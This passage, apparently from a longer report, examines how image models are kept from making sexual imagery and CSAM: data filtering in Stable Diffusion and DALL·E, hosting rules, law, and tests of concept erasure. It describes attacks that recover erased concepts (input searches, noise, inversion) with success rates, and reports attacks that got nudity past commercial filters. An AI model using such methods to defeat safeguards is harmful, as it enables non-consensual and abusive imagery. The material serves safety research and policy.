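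The first premise is hard to satisfy because the collections are so large. If a collection contains 50 million sexual pictures and a filter catches 99% of them, half a million remain for the model to learn from.

Even a filter that missed nothing might not stop a model from making sexual content, because image models can combine things that appeared only separately in their training data. This is how they can draw a corgi in a birthday hat without having been trained on a picture of one. A training set without nudity would still include swimwear, sculpture and a lot of bare skin, which a model could combine into a nude image.

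The third premise is easy to confuse with durable removal, which compares the effort of relearning a concept with the never-seen baseline, the effort of teaching it to a model that has never seen it. A perfectly filtered model has never seen the concept, so it meets that standard by definition, even if teaching it the concept takes only an hour of training on a cheap computer. For open weights, the case for filtering depends on how high that baseline is.

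### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI's GLIDE is an early case in which a filter did what its developers wanted. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, worried that their model would make convincing disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce. They withheld the full model, which has 3.5 billion weights, and released a smaller one along with a version of CLIP, the model behind the CLIP score, both trained on filtered data.

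The filter removed pictures of people from the training data. Creţu and colleagues report that the developers then could not get the model to draw a person with any prompt they tried, harmful or harmless. This supports the first two premises, at least for a concept as broad as "person", because removing pictures of people leaves little from which a model could piece one together. It doesn't test the third premise, because the developers tried prompts but did not try to teach the model about people. The released model was also smaller than the original, which may explain some of its failure to draw people.

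A model that cannot draw people is of little use to most customers. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI used a narrower filter that removed sexual and violent pictures but kept pictures of people in general. OpenAI found that this filter made the word "woman" 14% rarer in the captions, and the word "man" only 6% rarer. Either the collection contained more sexualised pictures of women, or the classifier flagged women more readily, or both.

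OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained a second classifier to distinguish the filtered collection from the unfiltered one, and used its output to estimate how much of each kind of picture the filter had removed. For example, if the filter cut 1,000 pictures of women to 860 and 1,000 pictures of men to 940, counting each remaining picture of a woman 1.163 times (1,000/860) and each remaining picture of a man 1.064 times (1,000/940) would make both groups count as 1,000 again. OpenAI reported that the correction brought the frequency of both words back to within about 1% of the original.

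The weights restore the balance between the groups but not the variety within them, since the model learns more from the same 860 pictures. In 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filter for DALL·E 3 and used narrower ones for the most explicit material, partly because the broad filter had removed so many pictures of women.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI tried filtering on a model that anyone could download, unlike DALL·E 2, which was a closed service. The company released the model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, in November 2022, three months after the first version. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes the training data as a subset of LAION-5B, the web collection also used to train the first versions, with adult content removed by a classifier that LAION had built.

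Mostaque explained the decision to users on the chat service Discord. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, using NSFW to mean "not safe for work". Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reports the same reasoning: Stability AI had to stop people from generating one or the other, children or pornography, because allowing both risked disaster. The company could not supervise a model after people had downloaded it, so it had to choose before release.

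Many users were angry. Artnet News found users on Reddit and Discord complaining that the company had betrayed the spirit of open source by taking decisions away from them. One user asked what had happened to the idea of a snapshot of the internet. Others told The Decoder or wrote in public channels that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting certain things, so nobody should block the new tools. One group planned to raise money for models without restrictions.

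Mostaque replied that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that contained both children and sexual content. He also pointed out that users could train sexual content back into the model, and compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that the community could top as it liked. One Reddit user welcomed this because the company would have fewer legal problems and the community would have a good model once it had added back what it wanted. Artnet News expected others to undo the restrictions quickly.

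In his second answer, Mostaque gives up the premise that it is hard to teach the model the concept later. If he was right, the filter limited what Stability AI itself released, and users who wanted more had to take an extra, deliberate step. That may have some value, since many people never take the step, but it is much less than supporters of filtering claim for models with open weights.

Users also complained that Stable Diffusion 2.0 no longer imitated certain artists or drew celebrities well, and suspected that Stability AI had removed the artists' work and pictures of celebrities from the training data too. Mostaque said it had not. The change came not from the filter but from a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, which replaced OpenAI's CLIP. The training data for CLIP had contained many more artists and celebrities.

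### Fewer people, and a looser filter

The filter did cause another complaint. Version 2.0 did well on buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but users had trouble getting good pictures of people, including fully clothed ones. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) conceded that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The company therefore loosened the filter to reduce false positives and trained the model further on the larger set of images that passed. It released the result as version 2.1 about two weeks after 2.0, and said that anatomy and hands had improved.

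Model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model's weights, show that Stability AI loosened its filter between versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion. LAION's classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, and the developer excludes pictures above a chosen threshold. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold for version 2.0 as 0.1, which it calls conservative, and the threshold for version 2.1 was 0.98.

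Suppose the classifier gives an explicit photograph a score of 0.99, a picture of a swimmer 0.4, and a picture of a mountain lake 0.01. The threshold of 0.1 excludes the explicit photograph and the swimmer, while the threshold of 0.98 excludes only the explicit photograph. The higher threshold also lets in any explicit picture that scores 0.9.

Stability AI made version 2.1 by training the existing model further rather than starting from scratch. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the smaller-format version took 220,000 extra training steps at the looser threshold, after 1.4 million at the strict one. The larger-format version, whose card appears as Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, took 55,000 more steps at 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98. The looser filter applied to about 14% of all steps for the smaller-format version and 8% for the larger.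 Both cards also contain a paragraph on training data, apparently left over from version 2.0, that mentions only the 0.1 threshold, so someone who read only that paragraph would think version 2.1 was strictly filtered.

### How much nudity remained

Three groups compared the filtered models with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues and Schramowski and colleagues tested version 2.0 on the I2P prompts. *Selective Amnesia* (2023), which proposes another erasure method, tested version 2.1 on the same prompts and on 1,000 pictures generated from a direct request for nudity. In the table, "explicit detections" are detections of female breasts or any genitalia, and one picture can contain several.

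| Test | What it counts | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, I2P | Pictures with an exposed body part | 796 | 417 (−48%) | – |
| Schramowski and colleagues, sexual prompts in I2P | Share of pictures rated inappropriate | 35% | 29% | – |
| *Selective Amnesia*, I2P | All detections | 809 | – | 555 (−31%) |
| *Selective Amnesia*, I2P | Explicit detections | 324 | – | 174 (−46%) |
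| *Selective Amnesia*, direct request | All detections | 3,845 | – | 2,785 (−28%) |
| *Selective Amnesia*, direct request | Explicit detections | 1,845 | – | 889 (−52%) |

The direct request is the most informative test here because most I2P prompts don't include a request for nudity, so a low count can mean that a model no longer produces it unprompted. With a direct request, version 2.1 still gave 889 explicit detections in 1,000 pictures, about half as many as the unfiltered model, so by the standards of this comparison it does not even suppress the concept.

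Schramowski and colleagues found a much smaller drop for version 2.0 than Gandikota and colleagues did, probably in part because their second classifier was broader. Across all seven I2P categories, the rate they measured barely changed, from 39% for version 1.4 to 40% for version 2.0. The filter targeted sexual material, so there was no reason to expect it to reduce violence or self-harm.

NudeNet's mistakes affect the other rows. *Selective Amnesia* reports that the detector often got a person's sex wrong and had a fairly high rate of false alarms for female genitalia. Gandikota and colleagues checked detections of male genitalia by hand and found 60% fewer in version 2.0 than in version 1.4, and none in their own erased model. In that category, at least, detector error does not explain the difference between filtering and erasure.

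Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, conclude that filtering the training data is not enough, because version 2.1 still makes inappropriate pictures. The conclusion may be right, but version 2.1 is a poor test of it because its last training steps used pictures that the strict filter would have rejected, including any sexual ones that scored below 0.98. The 417 pictures from version 2.0 are fairer evidence against strict filtering, but no row of the table shows how version 2.0 responds to a direct request.

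Part of the drop from 796 to 417 may have come from the change of text encoder, in which case the filter's effect was smaller than the full drop. People wrote the I2P prompts before version 2.0 existed, for models that used OpenAI's encoder, and many older prompts stopped working as intended with the new encoder.

### Why a filtered model still makes such pictures

Several explanations fit the results for version 2.0, and they bear on different premises.

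The classifier may have missed sexual pictures. Stability AI claims only that the filter "partially" mitigates the sexual content of LAION-5B, according to its model card. A strict threshold catches more of the uncertain cases, but it still misses sexual pictures that the classifier wrongly gives a very low score.

The model may also have learned to produce nudity by combining elements of pictures that were correctly kept, or that there was at least no clear reason to remove. Chen and colleagues point out that an abstract concept such as nudity doesn't correspond to an identifiable group of training pictures. Creţu and colleagues similarly note that "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define and therefore hard to filter. A painting of a bather, for example, might or might not count. Lowering the filter's threshold further would remove more of these pictures, but it would also remove more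 pictures of people.

The text encoder, whose training data the filter did not cover, may also have helped. It could still distinguish sexual words from others and pass that difference to the denoiser. This alone cannot show the denoiser what something it has never seen looks like, but it can direct the denoiser to related pictures it learned from. With GLIDE, OpenAI had also filtered the training data for the CLIP model it released.

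Finally, some of the 417 pictures were probably harmless, because the published total doesn't separate feet and armpits from the rest.

To find out which explanation matters most, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the filter, test them with the same prompts, and inspect what the filter let through.

### Illegal pictures in LAION-5B

For child abuse material, the obvious first step is to remove the illegal pictures. According to Creţu and colleagues, the makers of LAION-5B tried this before publishing the dataset in 2022, by comparing pictures with digital fingerprints of known material and searching for keywords.

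In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material among the links in LAION-5B, of which outside checks had confirmed 1,008. LAION-5B is a list of web addresses and captions, so anyone who used it for training would have downloaded whatever images were still at those addresses. LAION withdrew the collection within days. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after child-protection organisations had helped it find and remove 2,236 links.

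These are small numbers in a collection of more than five billion entries, and they show how hard the first premise is to meet. LAION was looking for material that is illegal almost everywhere and for which child-protection bodies keep lists of fingerprints, but a developer who wants to remove all adult nudity has no such lists. Cleaning the collection also did not change models already trained on the old version. The Stanford researchers recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards.

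### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Even a complete clean-up would not solve the problem Mostaque raised. A model that has learned what children look like and what adult sexual content looks like may combine the two, even if no picture in its training data combines them. Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit for responsible technology, therefore recommend, among other measures, that developers remove pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content.

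Developers can keep sexual content and images of children apart by removing either one from the training data, which also removes the pictures that show both. Stability AI removed the sexual content and kept the images of children. Creţu and colleagues studied removing the images of children instead, partly because "a person under 18" is a narrower and less ambiguous category than sexually explicit conduct. In experiments with a harmless stand-in for the illegal content, they found that this filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open ones.

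The choice also depends on what the model is for. A general image service has to depict children in family scenes, schoolbooks and advertisements, but can do without pornography. Removing sexual images from the training data therefore limits it less than removing images of children would, provided that the filter doesn't also remove many ordinary images of adults, as it did with Stable Diffusion 2.0. A developer who wants to permit adult material has to remove the images of children instead, which will make the model worse at subjects connected with them.

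Many companies have accepted the recommendations. Creţu and colleagues name OpenAI, Meta and Google. When Thorn and All Tech Is Human announced the first pledges in April 2024, the signatories also included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Stability AI. The pledges are voluntary, and each company decides how strict a filter to use and how to check that it works.

Outsiders can rarely judge how well a company has kept sexual content out of its training data. Stability AI named the classifier and thresholds it used for Stable Diffusion 2, so outsiders can see that version 2.1 had a much looser filter. Black Forest Labs, founded by several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, was less specific about FLUX.1 Kontext, an open-weights model from 2025. According to its model card, the company filtered the pre-training data for several categories of unsafe content, removed known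 CSAM from later training data with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, and then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to make abuse harder. The card doesn't include a threshold for the first filter or an estimate of what it missed.

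## The view that protection has to sit outside the model

Data filtering and concept erasure aim to produce weights that are safe to give to anyone. Some people doubt that this is possible for a capable image model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further. Mostaque conceded this when he told users they could put sexual content back into Stable Diffusion 2. On this view, protection has to come from access controls, checks on prompts and pictures, rules for the websites that host models, and law.

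Few people think protection should sit entirely outside the model, since most who want stricter hosts and laws also want developers to filter their training data. The view is still worth considering in full because its best argument doesn't depend on retraining.

### Why the weights may be the wrong place

Whether a sexual picture is abusive often depends on facts outside the picture, such as whether the person shown is real and agreed to it. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual and abusive sexual content. An edit to the weights can therefore only remove both or neither. The operator of a service, however, can refuse to edit photographs of real people, ask for proof of consent or close an account.

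An operator that finds a gap in its prompt filter can also close it the same day for every user. If the gap is in published weights, the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

Two releases in 2022 show the difference. In April, OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 as a closed service with prompt filters, output filters, user registration and account suspensions. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the model at scale to make sexual images of particular people. In August, Stability AI published the first Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement and an output checker. People could run the model on their own computers, where a licence is close to unenforceable and they could switch the checker off. Altered versions of the model became common tools for making non-consensual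 intimate imagery (sexual pictures of real people who have not agreed to them).

The comparison is confounded because OpenAI had also filtered its training data. A closed service with weaker controls did much worse. xAI deliberately let its closed video generator produce sexual content, and in late December 2025 users misused the image-editing feature of its Grok system on a large scale. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Because the weights were closed, xAI could have prevented this misuse with stronger controls.

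Even services that try to block nudity sometimes produce it. In tests by the security company White Circle in autumn 2026, Google's newest image model failed in 20.7% of attempts, up from 9.5% for its predecessor, and OpenAI's newest failed in 7.8%, up from 3.3%, according to EURweb. An attempt counted as a failure if any one of three pictures broke the nudity rules, so the rate per picture was probably lower. The tests were also deliberate attacks, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI's models have not become steadily worse at blocking nudity, since the older DALL·E 3 failed in 13.3% of attempts. The cause of the recent rise is unproven, but Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (2026) reports two guesses from White Circle, that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions or that companies may have put capability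 ahead of safeguards.

### The objection that partial removal raises the cost

A weakness of this view is that users of open weights can leave out the filters and checks. Any protection that stays with those models has to be in the weights, even if a determined user can undo it.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that such imperfect protection is worth having. Many of the people who make non-consensual sexual images are teenagers with little technical skill. If a model produces such images on request, they only have to type a prompt. Otherwise they need suitable hardware, training pictures and some knowledge of how to train a model, and many will give up. A model that is worse at making sexual images also produces fewer of them by accident, and a user who has deliberately undone a safeguard will find it harder to claim innocence in court.

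They compare this with online piracy. Pirated films are still available to anyone who looks hard enough, yet one study they cite concluded that removing links to pirated content from search results raises legal sales by 11–14%. This is reasonable evidence that small obstacles change what casual users do. But the search engines removed links without altering the films, so the analogy supports rules for hosts at least as well as it supports edits to a model.

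Those who think protection has to sit outside the model reply that very few people need to do the work of undoing safety training. If a skilled user spends 100 hours restoring what a developer removed, then shares the altered model with 10,000 people, the work comes to 36 seconds per person. People do share altered models in large numbers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. A casual user therefore often only has to find somebody else's altered copy.

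That leaves the factual question of whether people take the trouble to alter a filtered model or switch to an easier one.

### What people did with filtered and unfiltered models

Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion on a large website where users share altered models and the pictures they make with them. They counted the variants that users had tagged as sexual and the search results for sexual pictures. The last column below is calculated from their counts and ratios.

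| Generation | Sexual images in the training data | Search hits for sexual pictures | Variants tagged sexual | Sexual variants per other variant | Other variants (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Largely unfiltered | over 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| Successor of July 2023 | Not disclosed | over 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

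The drop from 37,075 sexual variants to 186 fits the claim that filtering discourages sexual use, but most of it reflects that people made few variants of any kind with Stable Diffusion 2. Sexual variants fell by a factor of about 200, and all other variants by a factor of about 80. The sexual share of all variants fell only by about half, from roughly 33% to 17%.

Users' complaints about Stable Diffusion 2 suggest that both the filter and the new text encoder contributed to its general unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues present the pattern as an association, and mention changes in the model's design and the community's preferences as other possible explanations.

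In the tests described earlier, version 2.1 could still draw nudity when asked directly, and anyone could have trained either version further. Hardly anyone did, presumably because Stable Diffusion 1 was still available and produced better sexual images. This supports the argument that extra work deters misuse, but only up to a point, because people who wanted sexual images would have a much stronger reason to do the 100 hours of work if every new open model were filtered and the old ones fell out of use. When a filter leads users to switch to another model, it reduces misuse of the filtered model by more than it reduces misuse overall.

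Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI went back to training on sexual content for the third generation. The company's technical report contains no details about this, so they base the inference largely on how people used the model.

The researchers also looked at ten popular families of open-weights video models. On Reddit, two families accounted for 86% of the search hits in sexual forums but only 40% of those in general ones. The figures count all sexual content, which the researchers treat as a proxy for non-consensual sexual content. The data also come from English-language sites and from search functions not designed for research.

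Here the link with filtering is much harder to establish. The developer of one of the two families reported in a single sentence that it had filtered all its training data for inappropriate content, and it didn't answer the researchers' questions. The evidence would fit a poor filter, a good filter whose effects users overcame with further training, or simply the family's quality at generating video. The other developers disclosed even less, and only one of them said, in a short email, that it had filtered sexual content. None reported any unlearning or similar training against such images, and none mentioned testing how its model behaved after users trained it further.

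Five of the ten models had licences that prohibited non-consensual imagery. One of those licences had two sections on the subject, and its model still accounted for 46% of the hits in the sexual forums, compared with 24% in the general ones. A licence is the easiest kind of outside protection to add, but on this evidence it doesn't protect much.

### Open models running on somebody else's computer

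The division into closed services and downloaded models leaves out a common case, in which people use an open model without downloading it. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open models, lets people put a model online as a "Space", a tool that others can use in a web browser. Somebody could check every prompt entered in a Space and every picture it produces.

For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers at AI Forensics, a European non-profit, took the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces on 25 June 2026 and asked each one, in plain words, to undress a woman in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture so that no real person was affected, and they did not try to get around any safeguard. Seven of the nine models complied.

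They also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces for signs of moderation. About 3% showed evidence of checks on the finished pictures, and none checked the prompts or uploaded images, according to Senator Margaret Hassan's letter to Hugging Face, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). These numbers measure something different from the test of nine models, because a Space without moderation may run a model that can't produce nudity, or one that nobody uses to produce it.

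To find out what users want from such tools, AI Forensics set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but did not edit images, and did not advertise them as sexual. The Spaces received 1,081 submissions in one week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all submissions | 790 |
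| Requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests of that kind aimed at women | 95% of those | 620 |
| Sexual requests that involved an apparent minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

The numbers in the last column follow from the percentages. They count requests rather than people, so retries would inflate the sexual share if people seeking sexual images retried failed requests more often than other users did. The sample also covers only people who went looking for an unfamiliar editing tool. Even so, a developer who puts a general image editor online without checks should expect many sexual requests.

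IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* reports that many of the requests were direct and undisguised. A simple check on prompts would probably have stopped many of them, and so would a model whose ability to make sexual content had been suppressed, because neither would have had to withstand a skilled attacker.

Hugging Face's rules already prohibit sexual content made without consent and any sexual content involving minors. Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, told the same outlet that the platform applied no safeguards and left them to each tool's developer, and that most developers add none. Hugging Face has reportedly acknowledged a gap and said it was working on it, but added that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. In August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space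 can produce such images, and reported finding Spaces that could. The prototype suggests that the company could find the worst tools without scanning every request. It doesn't refute the company's claim, since testing a tool once is a much smaller job than checking everything that passes through it.

### What hosts can and cannot stop

Hosts matter because there are few of them. Kamachee and colleagues describe a chain that runs from a small number of developers through a small number of distribution websites to many people who alter models, and then to a much larger number of users. A rule applied to those websites affects everyone further along the chain.

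In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, one of the main websites for altered image models banned those designed to recreate real people. The news site 404 Media called the ban a major blow to the makers of non-consensual sexual images. Two months later, it reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

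So the ban didn't remove the models from the internet. Yet 5,000 is far fewer than the almost 35,000 variants Hawkins and colleagues had counted, most likely because nobody re-uploaded the rest to that host. The two counts cover different periods and may not cover the same models. Other copies survive in private archives. The ban probably made such models harder to find for a while, and supporters of partial removal claim only the same benefit for their method.

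### The official counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and gets it taken down, has counted AI-generated CSAM since 2023. According to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024, so the number of still images must have fallen.

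The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) puts the figures at 6,310 and just over 4,500. In the same half-year, a British service that helps children get intimate images of themselves blocked received 420 reports of pictures that the child believed were faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

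The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. That total includes other offences, such as using AI to write instructions for grooming.

These counts show that the problem is growing, but they can't show which safeguard works. They depend on what analysts and companies look for as well as on what offenders make, and they don't separate images by the model that produced them or by whether that model was open. The IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, wants companies to "build tools which cannot be abused this way", and Watson reports that the organisation is asking for safeguards inside the image generators and for thorough tests before release. The IWF does not conclude from the counts that protection belongs outside the model.

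### What the law requires

Laws can apply to pictures, to the people who make them, or to the models and the companies behind them. Newer rules increasingly apply to models and their companies.

The European Union has banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery or CSAM, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026. According to the full report by AI Forensics, it covers systems built to make such images and those that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. A developer of a general image model therefore can't avoid the ban just because the model has other uses. The ban's effect will depend largely on which safeguards regulators accept as reasonable. An output checker that users can switch off may well be enough for a closed service but not for open weights, so the evidence on erasure and filtering is relevant to what a developer of open weights could offer instead.

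It is also unclear who is responsible for a tool on a hosting website. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports criticism that a ban aimed at apps will miss tools further up the supply chain. If the ban extends to systems without reasonable safeguards, many of those tools could fall under it, but the duty might lie with the model's developer, the person who put the tool online or Hugging Face. Senator Hassan asked the company to set out those roles in a reply by 20 August 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police unit for illegal online content.

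The EU ban is separate from criminal law on child abuse material. EU legislators were still negotiating new criminal rules in March 2026, when IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) called for those rules to cover AI-generated material in every form.

The United Kingdom went further in February 2025, when the government introduced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child sexual abuse material. Developing one carries up to five years in prison. The offence covers people who alter an open model for this purpose, whom no safeguard in the original weights is certain to stop. It doesn't require the original developer to make the alteration difficult.

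The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act targets people who distribute non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Some states also target developers. Arkansas's Act 827 of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake covered by the act, if the company had no "reasonable safeguards" in place. American law may limit such rules where everyone shown has consented, because courts in some places are likely to treat those images as protected speech.

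### Who may test a model for illegal content

Laws against CSAM also hinder people who want to prevent it, because the direct way to test whether a model can produce CSAM is to prompt it to do so, and a tester who succeeds has created an illegal image. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests under set conditions. As of 2025, US federal law had no general exemption of this kind, so a company that tested its own model this way risked prosecution.

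Researchers are therefore looking for tests that produce no pictures. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes a framework for finding out whether someone has fine-tuned a model on illegal images, by inspecting the model's weights and internal calculations. The framework still needs controlled experiments to show whether it works. Such a test could help a host decide whether to remove a suspicious upload. But it looks for signs of illegal training data, and a model without those signs may still be able to produce illegal images by combining what it learned from lawful ones.

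## Does erasure destroy the ability or steer around it?

Supporters and critics of fine-tuning disagree about whether an erasure edit destroys a model's ability to draw nudity or only steers the model away from it when a prompt asks for it. If the ability is gone, a developer can publish the weights with some confidence, but if it remains, anyone who finds another way to reach it can still use it. Researchers can't tell which has happened from ordinary prompts, so they have built tests that try to bring out the erased concept in other ways.

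### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two ways erasure might work, which they call guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. In avoidance, the edit changes where guidance pushes the unfinished picture, and may leave the model's knowledge of the concept intact. In destruction, guidance still pushes towards the concept, but the model gives pictures of it such a low probability that it draws something similar instead.

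| What to look at | Avoidance predicts | Destruction predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs and visual clues | They bring the concept back | They fail |
| Pictures the model makes instead | Varied, like pictures made without a prompt | Similar to one another, and close to the concept |
| Other concepts | Little damage | More damage, above all to related concepts |

To test the prediction about replacement pictures, Lu and colleagues strengthened several edits step by step and measured how far the pictures moved from the original concept. Two crude methods appeared to destroy the model's ability to draw the concept. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so the model gets worse at predicting pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. With both methods, the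 pictures kept moving away from the concept as the edit grew stronger, and often settled on one alternative.

With ESD, which trains the model to move away from a concept's name, the movement levelled off and the replacements varied. This suggests avoidance, even for ESD-u, which changes only weights outside the cross-attention layers. The researchers accept that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent replacements too, so this is only supporting evidence.

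### Tests on objects and art styles

In their main tests, Lu and colleagues compared seven erasure methods on the ten objects and three art styles mentioned earlier. Four were gradient ascent, the task vector and the two versions of ESD. The others were UCE, which calculates new text-reading weights directly, and RECE and STEREO, which are designed to withstand input search. None of the tests involved nudity.

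The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the same measure for concepts that were not erased. Art styles are excluded because the researchers scored them differently.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Search over the text representation | Search over prompts | Finishing a begun picture | Added noise | Concepts not erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
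| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

UCE appears to work on ordinary prompts, which produce the erased object in 4.4% of pictures. After a search over the text representation, the figure rises to 71.2%. With the right input, the model therefore draws the erased object almost as reliably as objects that were not erased, which it draws recognisably 75.0% of the time.

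In the fifth column, the original model did the first 5 of 50 steps and the erased model did the rest. When the original model did the first 10 steps, the figure for UCE rose from 42.7% to 62.1%. The figure for STEREO rose from 3.2% to the 21.2% mentioned earlier, which suggests that STEREO had not destroyed the concept. The figure for gradient ascent rose only from 1.1% to 3.2%.

Another test covered the centre of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill it in. The classifier recognised the object in 62–69% of each erased model's pictures, against 78% of the unedited model's, but these rates are of little use because the classifier is also given the uncovered part. A fairer measure is the CLIP score for how closely the filled-in area alone matches the concept's name. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for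 ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. This order only partly fits the theory, since ESD-u restored less of the concept than gradient ascent did. The task-vector model, which had withstood the input searches fairly well, filled in a recognisable part of a famous Van Gogh painting.

The noise test adds extra random noise during generation and needs no special prompt or picture. The theory is that if an edit only steers the model away from a concept, random noise may steer it back. The model makes several attempts, and a program keeps the one that looks most like the concept. For ESD-x, the erased object appeared in 30.7% of the selected pictures. In some cases the noise brought back a church that both input searches had failed to recover, even from models edited with STEREO or gradient ascent.

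Some of this effect comes from ordinary randomness. Standard image-generation procedures that add some noise produced the erased object in 13–21% of cases for UCE and the two versions of ESD. Compared with these procedures, the extra noise added little for UCE but doubled the rate for ESD-u.

Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that noise can recover an erased concept. They assume that traces of the concept remain in the model, so the argument isn't evidence that traces remain. They also prove only that the probability of generating the concept is above zero, which would be true of almost any picture if the noise is random enough.

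### The price of resistance

The methods that best resisted the tests also most reduced accuracy on other concepts, and no method in the study did well on both. Four methods kept that accuracy above 70%, but the erased object returned in 32–71% of their pictures after the search over the text representation. The three that held the return rate below 7% kept only 52–60% accuracy on other concepts.

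The unedited model has no published score on the other concepts, but in a related test it drew recognisable objects 78% of the time. The model scored about 3 percentage points lower than that after UCE and about 25 points lower after STEREO.

General damage to the model might also explain part of the resistance. A model that fails to draw nearly half of the objects it should still draw will sometimes fail to draw the erased one for the same reason. But damage can't explain all of the resistance, because STEREO's 6.3% after the search is far below its 52.8% on other concepts.

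Lu and colleagues suggest that drastically changing the probability of one concept also distorts related concepts. They point out that nobody has settled how far an ideal erasure should reach. For example, it is unclear whether a model that loses Van Gogh's style should also lose the related style of Edvard Munch. Nudity raises the same problem, and a method that thoroughly destroys a model's ability to depict it is more likely to damage the model's depictions of related subjects such as classical sculpture.

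### Running the model backwards

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) used a different test, which starts from a finished picture. They used a technique called inversion to work back to the random noise that would have produced the picture, then ran the erased model from that noise to see whether it reproduced the picture.

Success at this alone would mean little, since some bizarre starting point might produce almost any picture. The researchers therefore also asked how likely the starting noise was. Normally the system draws each of the 16,384 starting values independently from a standard bell curve, so the negative log-likelihood of the whole set z is

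(16,384 / 2) × log(2π) + ½ Σ zᵢ²

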